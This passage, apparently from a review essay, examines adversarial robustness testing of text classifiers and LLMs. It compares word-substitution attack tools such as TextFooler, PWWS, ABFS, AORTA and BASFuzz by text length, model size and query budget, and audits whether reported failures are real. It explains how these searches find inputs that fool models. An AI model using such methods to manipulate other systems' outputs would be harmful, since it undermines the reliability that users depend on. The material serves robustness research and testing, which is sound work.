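These figures also give a rough idea of how protection from redundancy grows with text length. The attack needed about 4.5 times as many changes to make BERT fail on IMDB as on MR, and 2.5 times as many for a simpler network that Hossam and colleagues tested. The ratio would be about 1 if redundancy offered no protection, and nearly 11 if protection grew in proportion to length. Redundancy made the search longer for both models, but it didn't prevent the failures.

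Similarity thresholds probably also allow more changes in long texts. One odd synonym changes the meaning of a 20-word sentence more than that of a 150-word review, so a threshold of 0.9 for the whole text may reject a swap in the sentence and accept it in the review. On two of the three services Li and colleagues tested, TextBugger changed more words in longer texts without lowering the measured similarity. So even in a benchmark with the same rules for every text, the search may have had more swaps to choose from in the long ones.

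The datasets also differ in more than length. An MR item is a single polished sentence from a critic, while a Yelp review is a customer's account of a visit. Short texts are also not always harder to break. SNLI had the shortest inputs in the benchmark by Yoo and colleagues, but attacks using HowNet synonyms and word importance ranking made BERT fail on 84.8 percent of SNLI items and only 53.6 percent of MR sentences. The tasks are different, and in SNLI a single changed noun can decide whether one sentence follows from another.

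These experiments show that a thorough search usually finds at least as many failures in reviews of 150 to 200 words as in single sentences, though a tight budget can reverse the result. None of them lengthened one set of texts while keeping everything else the same, so they don't support a general rule that long texts are harder or easier to break.

### Saving queries on longer texts

The clearest effect of text length was on the number of queries an attack needed, so several groups tried to reduce that number. Jin and colleagues had already found that TextFooler's query count grew almost in proportion to text length. It used between two and eight queries per word, with fewer per word on longer texts.

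Explain2Attack removes the ranking queries. Hossam and colleagues trained a separate network on similar data, such as Yelp reviews for an attack on IMDB, to pick out the words that matter most for the label. The tool then ranks words with that network and queries the system under test only to try synonyms. On IMDB, this reduced the average number of queries against BERT from 980.5 to 873.5, with about the same success rate, but on MR it made almost no difference.

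Ranking a 215-word IMDB review takes about 215 queries, but Explain2Attack saved only 107, half of what its design would suggest. The borrowed ranking was less accurate, so the tool had to change more words (22 on average instead of 18.7), and trying synonyms for the extra words offset much of the saving.

*BufferSearch* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2023) instead reduces the queries used to try synonyms, and leaves the word ranking unchanged. It records how far each synonym lowered the confidence score in earlier texts. When a word comes up again, it uses a statistical test to pick the synonyms that lowered the score most and skips the rest. BufferSearch used 32.6 percent fewer queries than TextFooler on average, with similar success rates.

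The relative saving in queries shrank as texts got longer. Against BERT, it was 40 percent on MR, 31 percent on Yelp and 28 percent on IMDB, and the trend was the same for two other classifiers. A method that doesn't change the ranking should show this trend, since ranking takes up a larger share of the queries in longer texts. The absolute saving still rose, from 58 queries per text on MR to 192 on IMDB.

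Testing with too few queries can make a model look far more robust than it is. Lv and colleagues compared BufferSearch with a simple random method on IMDB. The random method used 125 queries per text and left BERT with an accuracy of 62.8 percent, while BufferSearch used 502 queries per text and brought the accuracy down to 11.7 percent.

Other tools made larger savings. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021) compares reviews of different lengths within one dataset, Yelp. It reports that on the longest reviews, its method was twice as fast as TextFooler and 133 times as fast as particle swarm optimization. *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data* (2022) describes a method that divides a long text into blocks and uses the results of earlier queries to decide which positions to change next.

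### Small budgets and the first comparison with LLMs

Most of these tools need confidence scores. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) addresses the harder case in which the tester sees only the label and can make few queries. Its tool, also called LBA, replaces random words with synonyms until the label changes, then restores as many of the original words as it can. After that, it searches for a version closer to the original by proposing one new synonym at a time.

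LBA estimates whether a proposal is worth testing before it queries the classifier. The estimate combines the fluency of the new text and its similarity to the original with a record of which positions have mattered so far. Unlike a greedy search, LBA can return to a word it has already changed. Guo and colleagues set three query budgets for each dataset. The table shows the results against BERT at the smallest budget, alongside those of TextHoaxer, the older label-only tool that changed the fewest words at that budget.

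| Dataset | Average words | Query budget | Success rate (both tools) | Words changed by LBA | Words changed by TextHoaxer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 20 | 50 | 90.7% | 14.0% | 21.6% |
| AG's News | 43 | 100 | 78.0% | 14.3% | 25.4% |
| Yelp | 152 | 200 | 97.1% | 8.2% | 17.2% |
| IMDB | 215 | 400 | 87.3% | 4.2% | 14.1% |

LBA and TextHoaxer have the same success rate because they use the same random procedure to find initial failures. LBA then reduces the number of changed words further than TextHoaxer does, and the difference is greatest on the longest texts. On an average IMDB review, LBA changed about 9 words and TextHoaxer about 30.

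The success rates also overstate how well the tools work on short texts. Guo and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to label the texts LBA had altered. It gave the original label to 66.2 percent of the texts from MR, 94.7 percent from Yelp and 91.9 percent from IMDB. Multiplying these shares by the success rates suggests that LBA caused a misclassification without changing the correct label on about 60 percent of MR sentences, 92 percent of Yelp reviews and 80 percent of IMDB reviews. These estimates are rough because GPT-4o also mislabels some unaltered texts, but they widen the gap in favour of the long texts.

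With LLMs, the order was reversed. Using the same small budgets, Guo and colleagues attacked Llama 2 and Vicuna, two open models with 7 billion parameters, and a small version of GPT-4o. The success rate was lower on Yelp than on MR for all three:

- 63.1 percent against 89.6 percent for Llama 2;
- 74.7 percent against 96.6 percent for Vicuna;
- 50.7 percent against 71.7 percent for the GPT-4o model.

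The budgets alone can't explain the reversal, because BERT failed more often on Yelp with the same number of queries. The LLMs may make better use of the redundant evidence in a long review. But the success rate depends on whether random synonym swaps change the label within 200 queries, so a better search might find many of the failures that this one missed.

The texts called "long" in this work are still fairly short. Guo and colleagues class Yelp and IMDB as long-text datasets, with averages of 152 and 215 words. The average IMDB review is about as long as the average review Li and colleagues used in 2018, and would fill less than a page.

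## Experiments that apply the tools to LLM-based software

The claim about long texts and complex systems comes from a single set of experiments, in which Xiao and colleagues ran five older tools against one model, Llama-2-70b, for RITFIS. The same group has since tested nine more models in its work on AORTA, ABFS and BASFuzz, and those results can be used to check the claim for both long texts and complex systems.

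### Five older tools on Llama-2-70b

The group ran each tool on 1,000 texts from each dataset. TextFooler, TextBugger and PWWS search word by word. PWWS greedily swaps words for synonyms, ordering the swaps by a combination of how much each word matters and how far its best synonym lowers the confidence score. CheckList and StressTest hardly search. CheckList works through a list of language skills with ready-made edits, and StressTest adds distracting statements or random noise.

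The table gives the success rate on each dataset, followed by the average number of queries per successful test case.

| Tool | MR (20 words) | Financial Phrasebank (25 words) | AG's News (47 words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 74.1%, 531 queries | 65.9%, 452 queries | 51.9%, 691 queries |
| TextBugger | 65.9%, 308 queries | 63.9%, 127 queries | 53.9%, 307 queries |
| TextFooler | 63.8%, 315 queries | 65.2%, 95 queries | 48.1%, 476 queries |
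| CheckList | 23.8%, 42 queries | 40.2%, 33 queries | 8.1%, 30 queries |
| StressTest | 11.9%, 3 queries | 39.9%, 3 queries | 4.2%, 3 queries |

Xiao and colleagues concluded that the success rate falls as the average text gets longer, citing TextFooler, which succeeded more often on MR than on AG's News. All five tools did worst on AG's News, which has the longest texts. But only PWWS and TextBugger had success rates that fell with length across all three datasets. TextFooler, CheckList and StressTest succeeded more often on Financial Phrasebank than on MR, which has shorter texts.

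StressTest's results are the hardest to reconcile with the claim. It needs about three queries per success on every dataset, so a growing search space can't explain much about its results. Yet its success rate was 28 percentage points higher on Financial Phrasebank than on MR, although their average text lengths differ by only five words. Something other than length must cause most of that gap, and it could also cause the low rates on AG's News.

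Differences in the task may explain part of the fall. In MR and Financial Phrasebank, the task is to classify the sentiment of a sentence, which can depend on a single adjective. In AG's News, it is to classify the topic of a news item. A report on a football match may name two clubs, a player and a score, so replacing any one of them leaves the topic clear. The number of possible labels also differs, with two for MR, three for Financial Phrasebank and four for AG's News. Because the three datasets differ in at least three ways, these results can't show how much of the fall is due to length.

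The query counts don't follow length either. TextFooler needed more than three times as many queries per success on MR as on Financial Phrasebank.

The prompt also reduces the relative difference in length. With the 80-word prompt that AORTA uses for film reviews, the inputs would average about 100, 105 and 127 words. The tools may change any of those words except stop words, including those in the prompt, so the "lengthy" inputs would be only about a quarter longer than the shortest ones.

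### The same comparison on more models

The AORTA and ABFS papers report results for the same five older tools on five models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Their figures for those tools are identical, so they count as one set of evidence. For BASFuzz, Xiao and colleagues later ran PWWS, TextFooler and the group's own tools on five models from 2024. Averaging over the models in each set gives these success rates:

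| Tool | Models | MR | Financial Phrasebank | AG's News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | Earlier five | 70.3% | 79.4% | 54.9% |
| | Later five | 66.9% | 68.2% | 63.7% |
| TextFooler | Earlier five | 64.8% | 80.0% | 51.9% |
| | Later five | 70.9% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| ABFS | Earlier five | 73.7% | 85.2% | 63.5% |
| | Later five | 71.6% | 72.4% | 69.7% |
| AORTA's adaptive beam search | Earlier five | 79.7% | 86.4% | 78.2% |
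| | Later five | 74.7% | 74.0% | 71.3% |

AG's News has the lowest average in every row, but the gap is much smaller on the later models. For PWWS, the difference between MR and AG's News shrank from 15 points to 3. A general effect of length on the search should not depend so heavily on which models the group tested.

Some individual models do not follow the pattern. PWWS succeeded on 61.7 percent of the financial sentences and 73.7 percent of the longer news items with Yi-34b, and on 47.8 percent of MR reviews and 68.5 percent of AG's News items with Mistral-7B v0.3.

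The results also vary a good deal between runs that should be comparable. RITFIS and ABFS both tested PWWS on Llama-2-70b with the same three datasets, although only the ABFS paper specifies the chat version of the model. The success rate on MR was 74.1 percent in RITFIS and 51.0 percent in ABFS. On Financial Phrasebank, it was 65.9 percent in RITFIS and 83.2 percent in ABFS. In ABFS, PWWS also did better on AG's News (56.5 percent) than on MR, which reverses the order that the length claim predicts. The original 22-point fall from MR to AG's News is slightly smaller than the 23-point difference between the two papers' MR results.

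In the AORTA paper, Xiao and colleagues repeat the claim about text length with a more dramatic example, giving StressTest a success rate of 70.9 percent on Financial Phrasebank and 13.5 percent on AG's News. But in the paper's results table, StressTest averaged 42.5 percent on Financial Phrasebank and never exceeded 47 percent on any model. The fall between the two datasets is still large, but StressTest averaged only 24.0 percent on MR, the dataset with the shortest texts.

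### Best-first search and the failures that greedy search misses

Because greedy search discards the alternatives at each step, a poor early swap can leave it stuck. ABFS uses best-first search, which keeps the alternatives in a priority queue, a list that always returns its best entry. In ABFS the best entry is the altered text with the lowest confidence in the correct label. The search has four steps:

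1. Put the original prompt and text into the queue.
2. Take out the version with the lowest confidence and rank its words by deleting each one in turn.
3. Go through the words in that order, trying up to 25 synonyms from WordNet for each. Add a new version to the queue if it has a lower confidence than the best version so far.
4. Stop if a version changes the label, the query limit runs out or the queue is empty. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

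In an illustration by Xiao and colleagues, greedy search gets stuck at a confidence of 0.714. Best-first search returns to an earlier version, takes a different path and reaches 0.497. ABFS also adjusts the word ranking by adding the average change in each word's score over the last five rounds, so a single odd reading from the model has less influence on the order.

AORTA's adaptive beam search addresses the same weakness in another way, by changing the width of the beam after each round:

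b = b_min + (b_max − b_min) × (share of versions that improved).

In most experiments, b_min is 1 and b_max is 6. If three-fifths of the versions lowered the confidence in the last round, the search keeps four. It also backtracks by saving the best version from any round and putting it back if the worst version in the current beam is weaker.

Both papers measure what each part contributes by removing it. The tests all use Llama-2-13b.

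| Search | MR | Financial Phrasebank | AG's News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 89.1% | 84.7% | 46.0% |
| Best-first | 97.0% | 94.1% | 68.6% |
| Best-first with adjusted ranking (ABFS) | 98.1% | 95.7% | 70.8% |
| Standard beam | 88.5% | 89.2% | 47.6% |
| Beam with adaptive width | 90.0% | 92.4% | 52.5% |
| Beam with backtracking | 91.8% | 94.2% | 66.5% |
| Beam with both (AORTA) | 94.4% | 96.4% | 74.6% |

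This is the best evidence in the group's work that older searches miss failures, because only the search changes while the model and texts stay the same. Judging by the best-first result, greedy search missed failures in at least 23 percent of the texts on AG's News and at least 8 or 9 percent on the two datasets with shorter texts. Adding backtracking to beam search made a similar difference, with a gain of 19 points on AG's News and no more than 5 on the others. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a bad early choice does more damage on a longer text, which fits these results.

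There was also much more room to improve on AG's News. Greedy search had already broken 85 to 89 percent of the shorter texts, so no tool could have gained 23 points there. Of the texts that greedy search left unbroken, ABFS broke 82 percent on MR, 72 percent on Financial Phrasebank and only 46 percent on AG's News. The news items that neither search broke may be robust, or they may have failures that neither search can find.

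Like greedy search, ABFS can't find a failure that needs two swaps if neither swap has an effect on its own. It queues a version only if that version beats the best one so far, so it never queues either single-swap version and never tries the pair.

In its successful test cases, ABFS changed an average of about 1 percent of the words in the combined input, or roughly one word if the input is 100 to 127 words long. These tests therefore provide a lot of evidence about single synonym substitutions but very little about combinations of changes.

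### Does a larger model defeat the tools?

The second half of the RITFIS claim concerns structurally complex systems, by which the group means the model or software under test. The only direct measure of complexity in these studies is the number of parameters. If larger models were harder for the tools to test, the tools' success rate would fall as the number of parameters rose. The table averages each tool's results over the three datasets.

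| Parameters | PWWS, earlier models | ABFS, earlier models | PWWS, later models | ABFS, later models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 63.5% | 64.7% | 59.3% | 60.0% |
| 13 or 14 billion | 73.3% | 88.2% | 58.3% | 82.2% |
| 20 billion | 68.7% | 77.7% | 74.7% | 74.0% |
| 34 billion | 71.9% | 76.6% | 75.4% | 75.9% |
| 70 billion | 63.6% | 63.6% | 63.7% | 64.2% |

There is no trend with model size in either set. The 70-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter models both had fairly low rates, and PWWS did almost exactly as well on the largest of the earlier models as on the smallest.

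Most of these models also come from different companies, with different training data and methods, so size is not the only difference between rows. Llama-2-13b and Llama-2-70b are the closest to a fair comparison. The average success rate of PWWS was 10 points lower on the larger model, but almost entirely because the rate on MR fell from 89.1 to 51.0 percent. On AG's News, the rate rose from 46.0 to 56.5 percent.

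A different experiment gives more support to the idea that the larger Llama 2 is more robust. Xiao and colleagues took test cases that had fooled one of the two models and tried them on the other. For all four tools and all three datasets, cases from the larger model fooled the smaller one more often than the reverse. With TextFooler on MR, for instance, 72.8 percent of the cases from the larger model fooled the smaller one, while 34.0 percent of the cases from the smaller model fooled the larger one.

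This advantage did not carry over to a pair of models from different families. In the BASFuzz translation tests, altered texts made for Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, worked on Llama 3, with 70 billion, between 73 and 90 percent of the time. Texts made for Llama 3 worked on Phi-4 only 30 to 66 percent of the time. Xiao and colleagues attribute the smaller model's greater resistance to its more recent design and training.

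ABFS itself shows a limit on Llama-2-70b, the largest of the earlier models, where an older tool beat it on every dataset. TextFooler led by 3.4 points on Financial Phrasebank, and PWWS led by 1.3 points on AG's News and 1.0 on MR. Over all 15 combinations of model and dataset, ABFS averaged 74.1 percent and PWWS 68.2 percent, and ABFS had the highest rate of the six tools in 11. The Llama-2-70b margins are small compared with the differences between the group's own runs, but they don't suggest that best-first search is better suited to large models.

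AORTA's adaptive beam search beat all the older tools on Llama-2-70b, with a success rate of 70.9 percent on AG's News against 56.5 percent for PWWS. Its average over all 15 combinations is 81.5 percent in the paper's results table but 86.1 percent in the abstract. The outlier was AG's News with Mistral-7b, where adaptive beam search succeeded on 98.1 percent of texts and no other tool exceeded 45 percent. It also changed 9 percent of the combined input, or about 11 words. On the later version of Mistral in the BASFuzz tests, its success rate was 66.9 percent, slightly below that of ABFS.

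In all four studies, the "software" is a prompt and a direct call to a model, so none of them tests complexity in the wider sense of software built around a model. Xiao and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that many products depend mainly on the underlying model. That may be true of a simple classifier, but these experiments have no retrieved documents, tool calls or earlier conversation in which a perturbation could spread or disappear.

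### The drop from BERT to LLMs

Xiao and colleagues argue that older tools are too weak for LLMs, mainly by comparing LLMs with earlier networks. They report that TextFooler succeeds on 88.5 percent of AG's News items and 87.5 percent of MR reviews when it tests BERT, but on 38.4 and 49.0 percent when it tests Llama-2-70b. They call this a critical gap in testing because the undetected failures will reach users.

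That conclusion holds only if the missing failures exist. A more robust model would produce the same fall in the success rate even if the tool worked properly. The comparison can't distinguish these explanations, and several other things also differ between the experiments. BERT was not among the models in the ABFS experiments, so its figures come from a different set-up. With Llama 2, the tool can also alter the prompt, and it must use a written confidence score instead of a calculated probability.

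Llama-2-70b also makes the gap look unusually wide, because TextFooler had its lowest success rate on AG's News with that model and nearly its lowest on MR. On Yi-34b, TextFooler succeeded on 73.5 percent of AG's News items and 80.0 percent of MR reviews, so the same comparison would have shown falls of 15 and 7.5 points instead of 50 and 38.5.

The tool does seem to explain part of the fall. On Llama-2-70b, adaptive beam search succeeded on 70.9 percent of AG's News items, 32.5 percentage points more than TextFooler. If those failures are real, the model was much more fragile than TextFooler's result suggested. But some of the difference may come from adaptive beam search's looser rules. TextFooler rejects edits that fall below a similarity threshold, whereas adaptive beam search takes synonyms from WordNet, and its main restriction is that it skips stop words.

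A low success rate from a single tool is weak evidence that a model is robust. The BASFuzz study tested Yi-1.5-34B on AG's News with two greedy tools. PWWS succeeded on 75.3 percent of texts, while GreedyFuzz, a simple comparison tool that the researchers built, succeeded on 2.2 percent. A tester who ran only GreedyFuzz would have concluded that the model was almost perfectly robust.

A fairer comparison between BERT and LLMs would use the same procedure and kind of feedback for both. The label-only tests by Guo and colleagues come closer to this because they gave every model the same small query budget. On the short MR reviews, Llama 2 and Vicuna failed roughly as often as BERT, and only the small GPT-4o model was clearly harder to fool. The large drops that Xiao and colleagues report are not a general property of LLMs, and may partly reflect how their tools measure a model's confidence.

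### Searching with a confidence score that the model writes

All of the group's classification searches rely on the confidence score that the model writes in its answer. Deleting one word from a long text may not change that score, so the success rate on long texts could be low because the score is too coarse to guide the search, even if the texts have many weak spots.

The score can also change for no good reason. If it drops from 0.950 to 0.850 after a harmless swap, a greedy search will keep the swap and build on it.

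The studies don't measure how much these problems affect the results. All ten models have public weights, so a tester could easily read the actual probability of each label and run the same search once with that probability and once with the written score. Comparing the success rates would show how much the written score weakens the search.

Random variation in the answers can push the success rate the other way. LLMs often choose their words partly at random, so the same input can produce different labels. Suppose a model gives a stray wrong answer to one query in 200, whatever the edit. A search that makes 450 queries, about the average for PWWS in RITFIS on the financial sentences, has a 90 percent chance of getting at least one stray answer and may report it as a failure. Sending each successful test case to the model several more times would correct for this. Averaging three runs of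 the whole experiment, as the AORTA and ABFS studies do, doesn't, because each run has the same chance of picking up stray answers.

### Searches that took too long to include

These comparisons omit the strongest search methods from the earlier literature. In preliminary tests for AORTA, Xiao and colleagues found that genetic algorithms and particle swarm optimization took more than 500 minutes per test case. For BASFuzz, they set a limit of 180 minutes per successful test case, which also excluded tools that use a second neural network to suggest replacements, because those took more than 300 minutes.

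Even the tools that remained are slow. In RITFIS, PWWS took an average of 2,626 seconds, or about 44 minutes, for each success on AG's News. Its 519 successes would take nearly 16 days if the searches ran one after another. The searches are slow mostly because each query to the model took roughly three to four seconds. At that speed, 500 minutes is enough for about 8,000 queries.

Leaving out such slow searches is reasonable, but particle swarm optimization found many failures in BERT that a ranked greedy search had missed. Without a similarly thorough search on an LLM, nobody knows how many failures ABFS and adaptive beam search miss. A small trial would help. At 500 minutes each, 50 texts would take about 17 days on one machine, or less than two days on ten.

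### From labels to translations

Testing is easy in classification, where a label is either the expected one or not, but harder in translation, where a sentence can have many correct versions. BASFuzz therefore uses the BLEU score, which measures how many sequences of one to four words a translation shares with a human reference. BLEU runs from 0 to 1, and Xiao and colleagues count a test as successful when the score drops below 0.2. Their opening example is a contract in which small changes to the German wording turned permission to terminate into an obligation to do so.

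The group tested translation from Czech, German and Russian into English on the five later models. Its earlier tools became less effective, with losses that the paper puts at 14 to 85 percent. These are relative losses, and the two ends of the range come from very different tools:

- Adaptive beam search fell from an average success rate of 73.3 percent on classification to 62.9 percent on translation, a relative loss of 14 percent.
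- ABFS fell from 71.2 to 58.7 percent, a loss of 18 percent.
- GreedyFuzz fell from 33.1 to 4.9 percent, a loss of 85 percent.

The worst figure therefore comes from a basic comparison tool that was already weak on classification, while the two more advanced searches kept more than four-fifths of their effectiveness.

Even these losses are hard to interpret, because success means changing a label in one task and pushing a BLEU score below 0.2 in the other, and the two are not equally difficult. A threshold of 0.3 would have made every tool look better on translation. BLEU also penalises a correct translation that uses different words from the reference. Still, the figures show that a search built around label confidence can work on generated text if the tester replaces confidence with another score.

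MORPHEUS, an older tool designed for translation, had an average success rate of 72.4 percent, higher than ABFS and adaptive beam search. BASFuzz had the highest rate, 77.7 percent, and altered 3.7 percent of the words, compared with 17.4 percent for MORPHEUS. It also needed 2,164 fewer seconds per success than MORPHEUS, or 83 percent less time, which implies about seven minutes instead of 43.

BASFuzz differs from ABFS in a way that matters for combined changes. If a swap makes the translation worse, as the search intends, BASFuzz accepts it. If a swap leaves the BLEU score higher than it was for the original text, BASFuzz may still accept it, with probability

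p = exp(−d/T),

where d is the rise in the score and T is a "temperature" that starts at 1 and falls slowly. A rise of 0.1 gives a 90 percent chance of acceptance at the start. After 20 rounds, T has dropped to about 0.52 and the chance is still 83 percent. A swap with no effect always passes this filter, since d is then zero. It still has to survive the next step, which favours the more damaging versions when it fills the beam. BASFuzz can therefore carry a harmless-looking change forward and combine it with another, which ABFS can't do.

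On Phi-4, the full method succeeded 8 to 10 points more often than a standard beam search. That comparison measures the combined effect of the acceptance rule and the changing beam width, and it doesn't show how many of the extra failures needed two changes together.

The translation results also suggest that the tools work on larger models. Adaptive beam search had its highest average success rate, 75.4 percent, on Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, and its lowest, 49.7 percent, on Phi-4, the second smallest of the five models.

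### How old the tested models are

All ten models in the group's experiments date from 2023 or 2024. Between the earlier and later sets, the average success rate of PWWS on classification fell from 68.2 to 66.3 percent, and TextFooler's rose from 65.5 to 67.9 percent. These older tools performed about as well on the later models, but a comparison across one generation is a weak basis for predicting how they would do on models from late 2026.

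More recent work still uses the older tools. *RTD-Guard* (2026) presents a method for detecting altered texts and evaluates it with four word-level attacks that it calls state-of-the-art, including TextFooler and PWWS. It leaves out typos because spell-checkers often catch them, and rewritten sentences because such attacks succeed less often and tend to change the meaning. The 2026 experiments by Guo and colleagues used LLMs from 2023 and 2024. *STELLAR* (2026) and *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) test whole applications, and both cite search methods from the testing of automated driving systems.

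AORTA's prompts, like its models, are now dated. The instructions forbid explanations, so the model has to give a label and a score without first working through the text in writing. Many current models reason at length before they answer. That could help a model recover from an odd synonym, but it would also make every query slower and more expensive, so a search that took 44 minutes per success in 2024 might now take hours.

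## Audits of whether a reported failure is real

Testing tools usually count a changed label as a failure even when the edit has changed the correct answer. In one ABFS example, the edit replaced "boosting" with "dampening" in a market report. OpenAI's o1-preview model labelled the original report positive with 95 percent confidence and the edited one negative with 70 percent confidence. Xiao and colleagues warn that the second answer could lead investors to sell shares unnecessarily. But the edited report contains both good news (markets rose) and bad news (optimism fell), so a negative label with lower confidence fits it well.

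The figure combines word replacement with deleted characters and inserted symbols, techniques that Xiao and colleagues say "contradict the core objective of robustness testing", which is to make slight changes that keep the meaning. ABFS only swaps synonyms, so its test cases should be better than this one, but Xiao and colleagues didn't have people check them. They report the change rate and the perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts the text, and prefer such metrics to human evaluation because they are more reproducible. Neither metric would expose the change from "boosting" to "dampening", which replaces one word and leaves the text just as fluent.

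### What human readers found

Other researchers did ask readers, mostly about tools that predate LLM testing. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined TextFooler and an attack based on a genetic algorithm. The researchers took 100 successful test cases for each combination of tool and dataset and showed each one, next to the original text, to ten online workers. The workers rated their agreement that the changes "preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for the genetic algorithm, both below the researchers' standard of 4.

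The wording of the question matters because people tend to call two texts similar when they share most of their words, even if the meaning differs. Earlier studies often asked how "similar" two texts were.

One TextFooler test case changed a film review from "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", and BERT's label went from negative to positive. Another replaced a "powerful" story with a "pompous" one, which turned praise into criticism. BERT may have labeled both edited reviews correctly.

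Morris and colleagues then used further surveys to find limits strict enough for readers to agree, on average, that the meaning was preserved. They raised the minimum similarity between the old and new word from 0.5, the value in the version of TextFooler they tested, to 0.9. They also set the minimum similarity between the original and altered passages at 0.98 and added an automatic grammar checker. The table gives the results against BERT, with the average text lengths reported by Jin and colleagues and by Guo and colleagues.

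| Dataset | Average words | Success, original limits | Success, strict limits | Meaning rating, original limits | Meaning rating, strict limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 20 | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Yelp | 152 | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| IMDB | 215 | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |

The success rate fell by at least 71 percentage points on every dataset, but some of the lost successes were real. The original TextFooler fooled BERT by changing a "passable date film" to a "presentable" one, which most readers would probably accept, but the strict version found no way to fool BERT on that review. The true failure rate lies between the rates in the two columns, which are too far apart for either to be a good measure of robustness.

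The choice of limits mattered far more than the choice of search. In a separate comparison on MR, replacing TextFooler's greedy search with the genetic algorithm raised the success rate from 91.1 to 95.0 percent under the original limits and from 10.6 to 12.0 percent under the strict ones. The genetic algorithm used more than 40 times as many queries. ABFS sets no threshold for whole-passage similarity, so looser limits may also explain part of its lead over TextFooler on LLMs.

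*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), the largest human study, covers more tools and tests something closer to the oracle's assumption. It reports a survey of 378 adults on more than 3,000 texts, some original and some altered by one of nine word-replacement tools. All the texts came from the three review datasets in the table above, and all the altered ones had fooled DistilBERT. Participants labeled texts as positive or negative without seeing the original version. They correctly labeled 88.78 percent of the original texts and 71.86 percent of the altered ones.

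Readers also disagree with the official label on some unaltered reviews, so the difference between those figures is more informative than the second figure alone. If readers are equally accurate on altered and unaltered reviews, and each edit either keeps or reverses the correct label, then the edits reversed it in about 22 percent of the altered reviews, and that share of the reported failures would be false.

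The share of altered texts that readers gave the original label varied widely by tool. It was 55.4 percent for BAE and CLARE, little better than guessing. Both tools use a language model to choose words that fit the sentence, and in a film review "dull" fits as well as "superb". The share was 63.5 percent for a particle swarm tool, 74.8 percent for PWWS and 85.9 percent for TextFooler, which was not significantly below the share for the original texts. By the same rough calculation, about 4 percent of the failures found with TextFooler and 18 percent of those found with PWWS would be false.

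TextFooler does much better here than in the earlier study, probably because the questions were different. The oracle's criterion is the label, and an edit can damage the meaning of a review while leaving it clearly negative.

Participants also identified 60.3 percent of the altered texts as computer-altered. How much that matters depends on the threat model. A scammer needs a message that looks normal to the victim, so an odd-sounding one is a weak attack. But a company that wants its software to handle text from hurried typists and non-native speakers can learn something from odd-sounding text, as long as the correct answer is still clear.

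### How many of the synonyms are synonyms

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, looked for the cause of these bad edits. They used software to classify the 26,600 word substitutions that PWWS made in 4,140 successful test cases on AG's News. Only 20.2 percent of the new words were synonyms of the original word as used in that sentence (16.2 percent according to a table in the paper's appendix). About three-quarters were synonyms of the original word in some other sense.

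WordNet lists separate synonyms for each sense of a word, but PWWS pools them, so it may choose a synonym for the wrong sense. In "I highly recommend it", the verb means to express a good opinion, and the matching synonym is "commend". WordNet also lists "urge", for the sense of pushing for something, so PWWS may produce "I highly urge it". ABFS probably makes the same mistake, because it filters its WordNet synonyms by part of speech and by similarity to the original word, but not by sense.

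Similarity scores can't reliably filter out these words. Chiang and Lee measured how well the word vectors used in TextFooler separate correct synonyms from other candidates, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The vectors scored 0.980 against antonyms but only 0.627 against synonyms for the wrong sense of the word. When passages were compared, however, swapping in antonyms left the similarity score about as high as swapping in synonyms. Even with random common words swapped into up to ten places, the average similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or above, and many tools set their threshold at around 0.85 or lower.

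The grammar checker that Morris and colleagues added is also unreliable. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news items that the checker had passed and changed an average of 4.37 verbs in each to the wrong form, but the checker found an average of only 0.97 errors per item. A search that can keep any change the checker accepts will tend to find the errors the checker misses, and the strict version of TextFooler did often produce verbs in the wrong form.

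A bad synonym doesn't always make a false failure, though. One PWWS test case changes "Around the world" to "Around the cosmos" and has a scientist analysing a poisoned politician's "lineage" instead of his blood. The sentence is strange, but its correct label is still world news. Using WordNet, Chiang and Lee found that about 91 percent of TextFooler's swaps against BERT on AG's News were not synonyms, antonyms or other forms of the original word. Yet readers in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues usually gave TextFooler's altered reviews the original label. The WordNet count therefore measures the quality of the edits, and would greatly overstate the number of false failures if used to estimate it.

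### Doubtful expected answers in a test of newer models

A test can expect the wrong answer even when its edits are written by hand. In *Test It Before You Trust It*, Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 chat messages and 50 yes-or-no questions. They wrote nearly all the altered versions themselves and compared each model's answers to the original and altered versions. The answer should stay the same after most types of edit, but under the framework's rule, negation should reverse it.

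Some of the reported bugs look real. Gemini changed its answer to a question about multiple sclerosis when two letters in "sclerosis" were swapped. GPT-4o changed its answer about whether an anchovy could survive until the 25th US census when the fish was mentioned in a separate opening phrase.

Other reported failures are doubtful. GPT-4o answered "yes" when asked whether Orange County, California requires airplanes to be quiet, and "no" when the word was "silent". A county can require quiet airplanes, but no airplane is silent, so both answers make sense. Another question asked whether it would be impossible to seat every US Chief Justice on a Boeing 737. The model changed its answer when the question specified every female Chief Justice. No woman has ever been Chief Justice, so the question has no natural answer, and the changed reply is weak evidence of the gender bias the test was meant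 to detect.

The negation rule has a more basic fault, which is that it can count correct answers as failures. One of the examples changes "would it be common to find a penguin in Miami?" to "would it be not uncommon". The two negatives largely cancel out, so a correct model should give the same answer to both questions. The rule would count that as a failure. Negation had the lowest pass rates on the questions. Without background information or worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o passed 33 of 50 negation tests and Gemini passed 30. Those scores can't be used to judge how well the models handle negation until someone checks each expected answer.

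### Why the safeguards weaken with length

Testing tools usually try to keep the correct answer unchanged by limiting the share of words changed, the loss of similarity or the loss of fluency. These measures are normally averages over the text, so one decisive word counts for less as the text gets longer.

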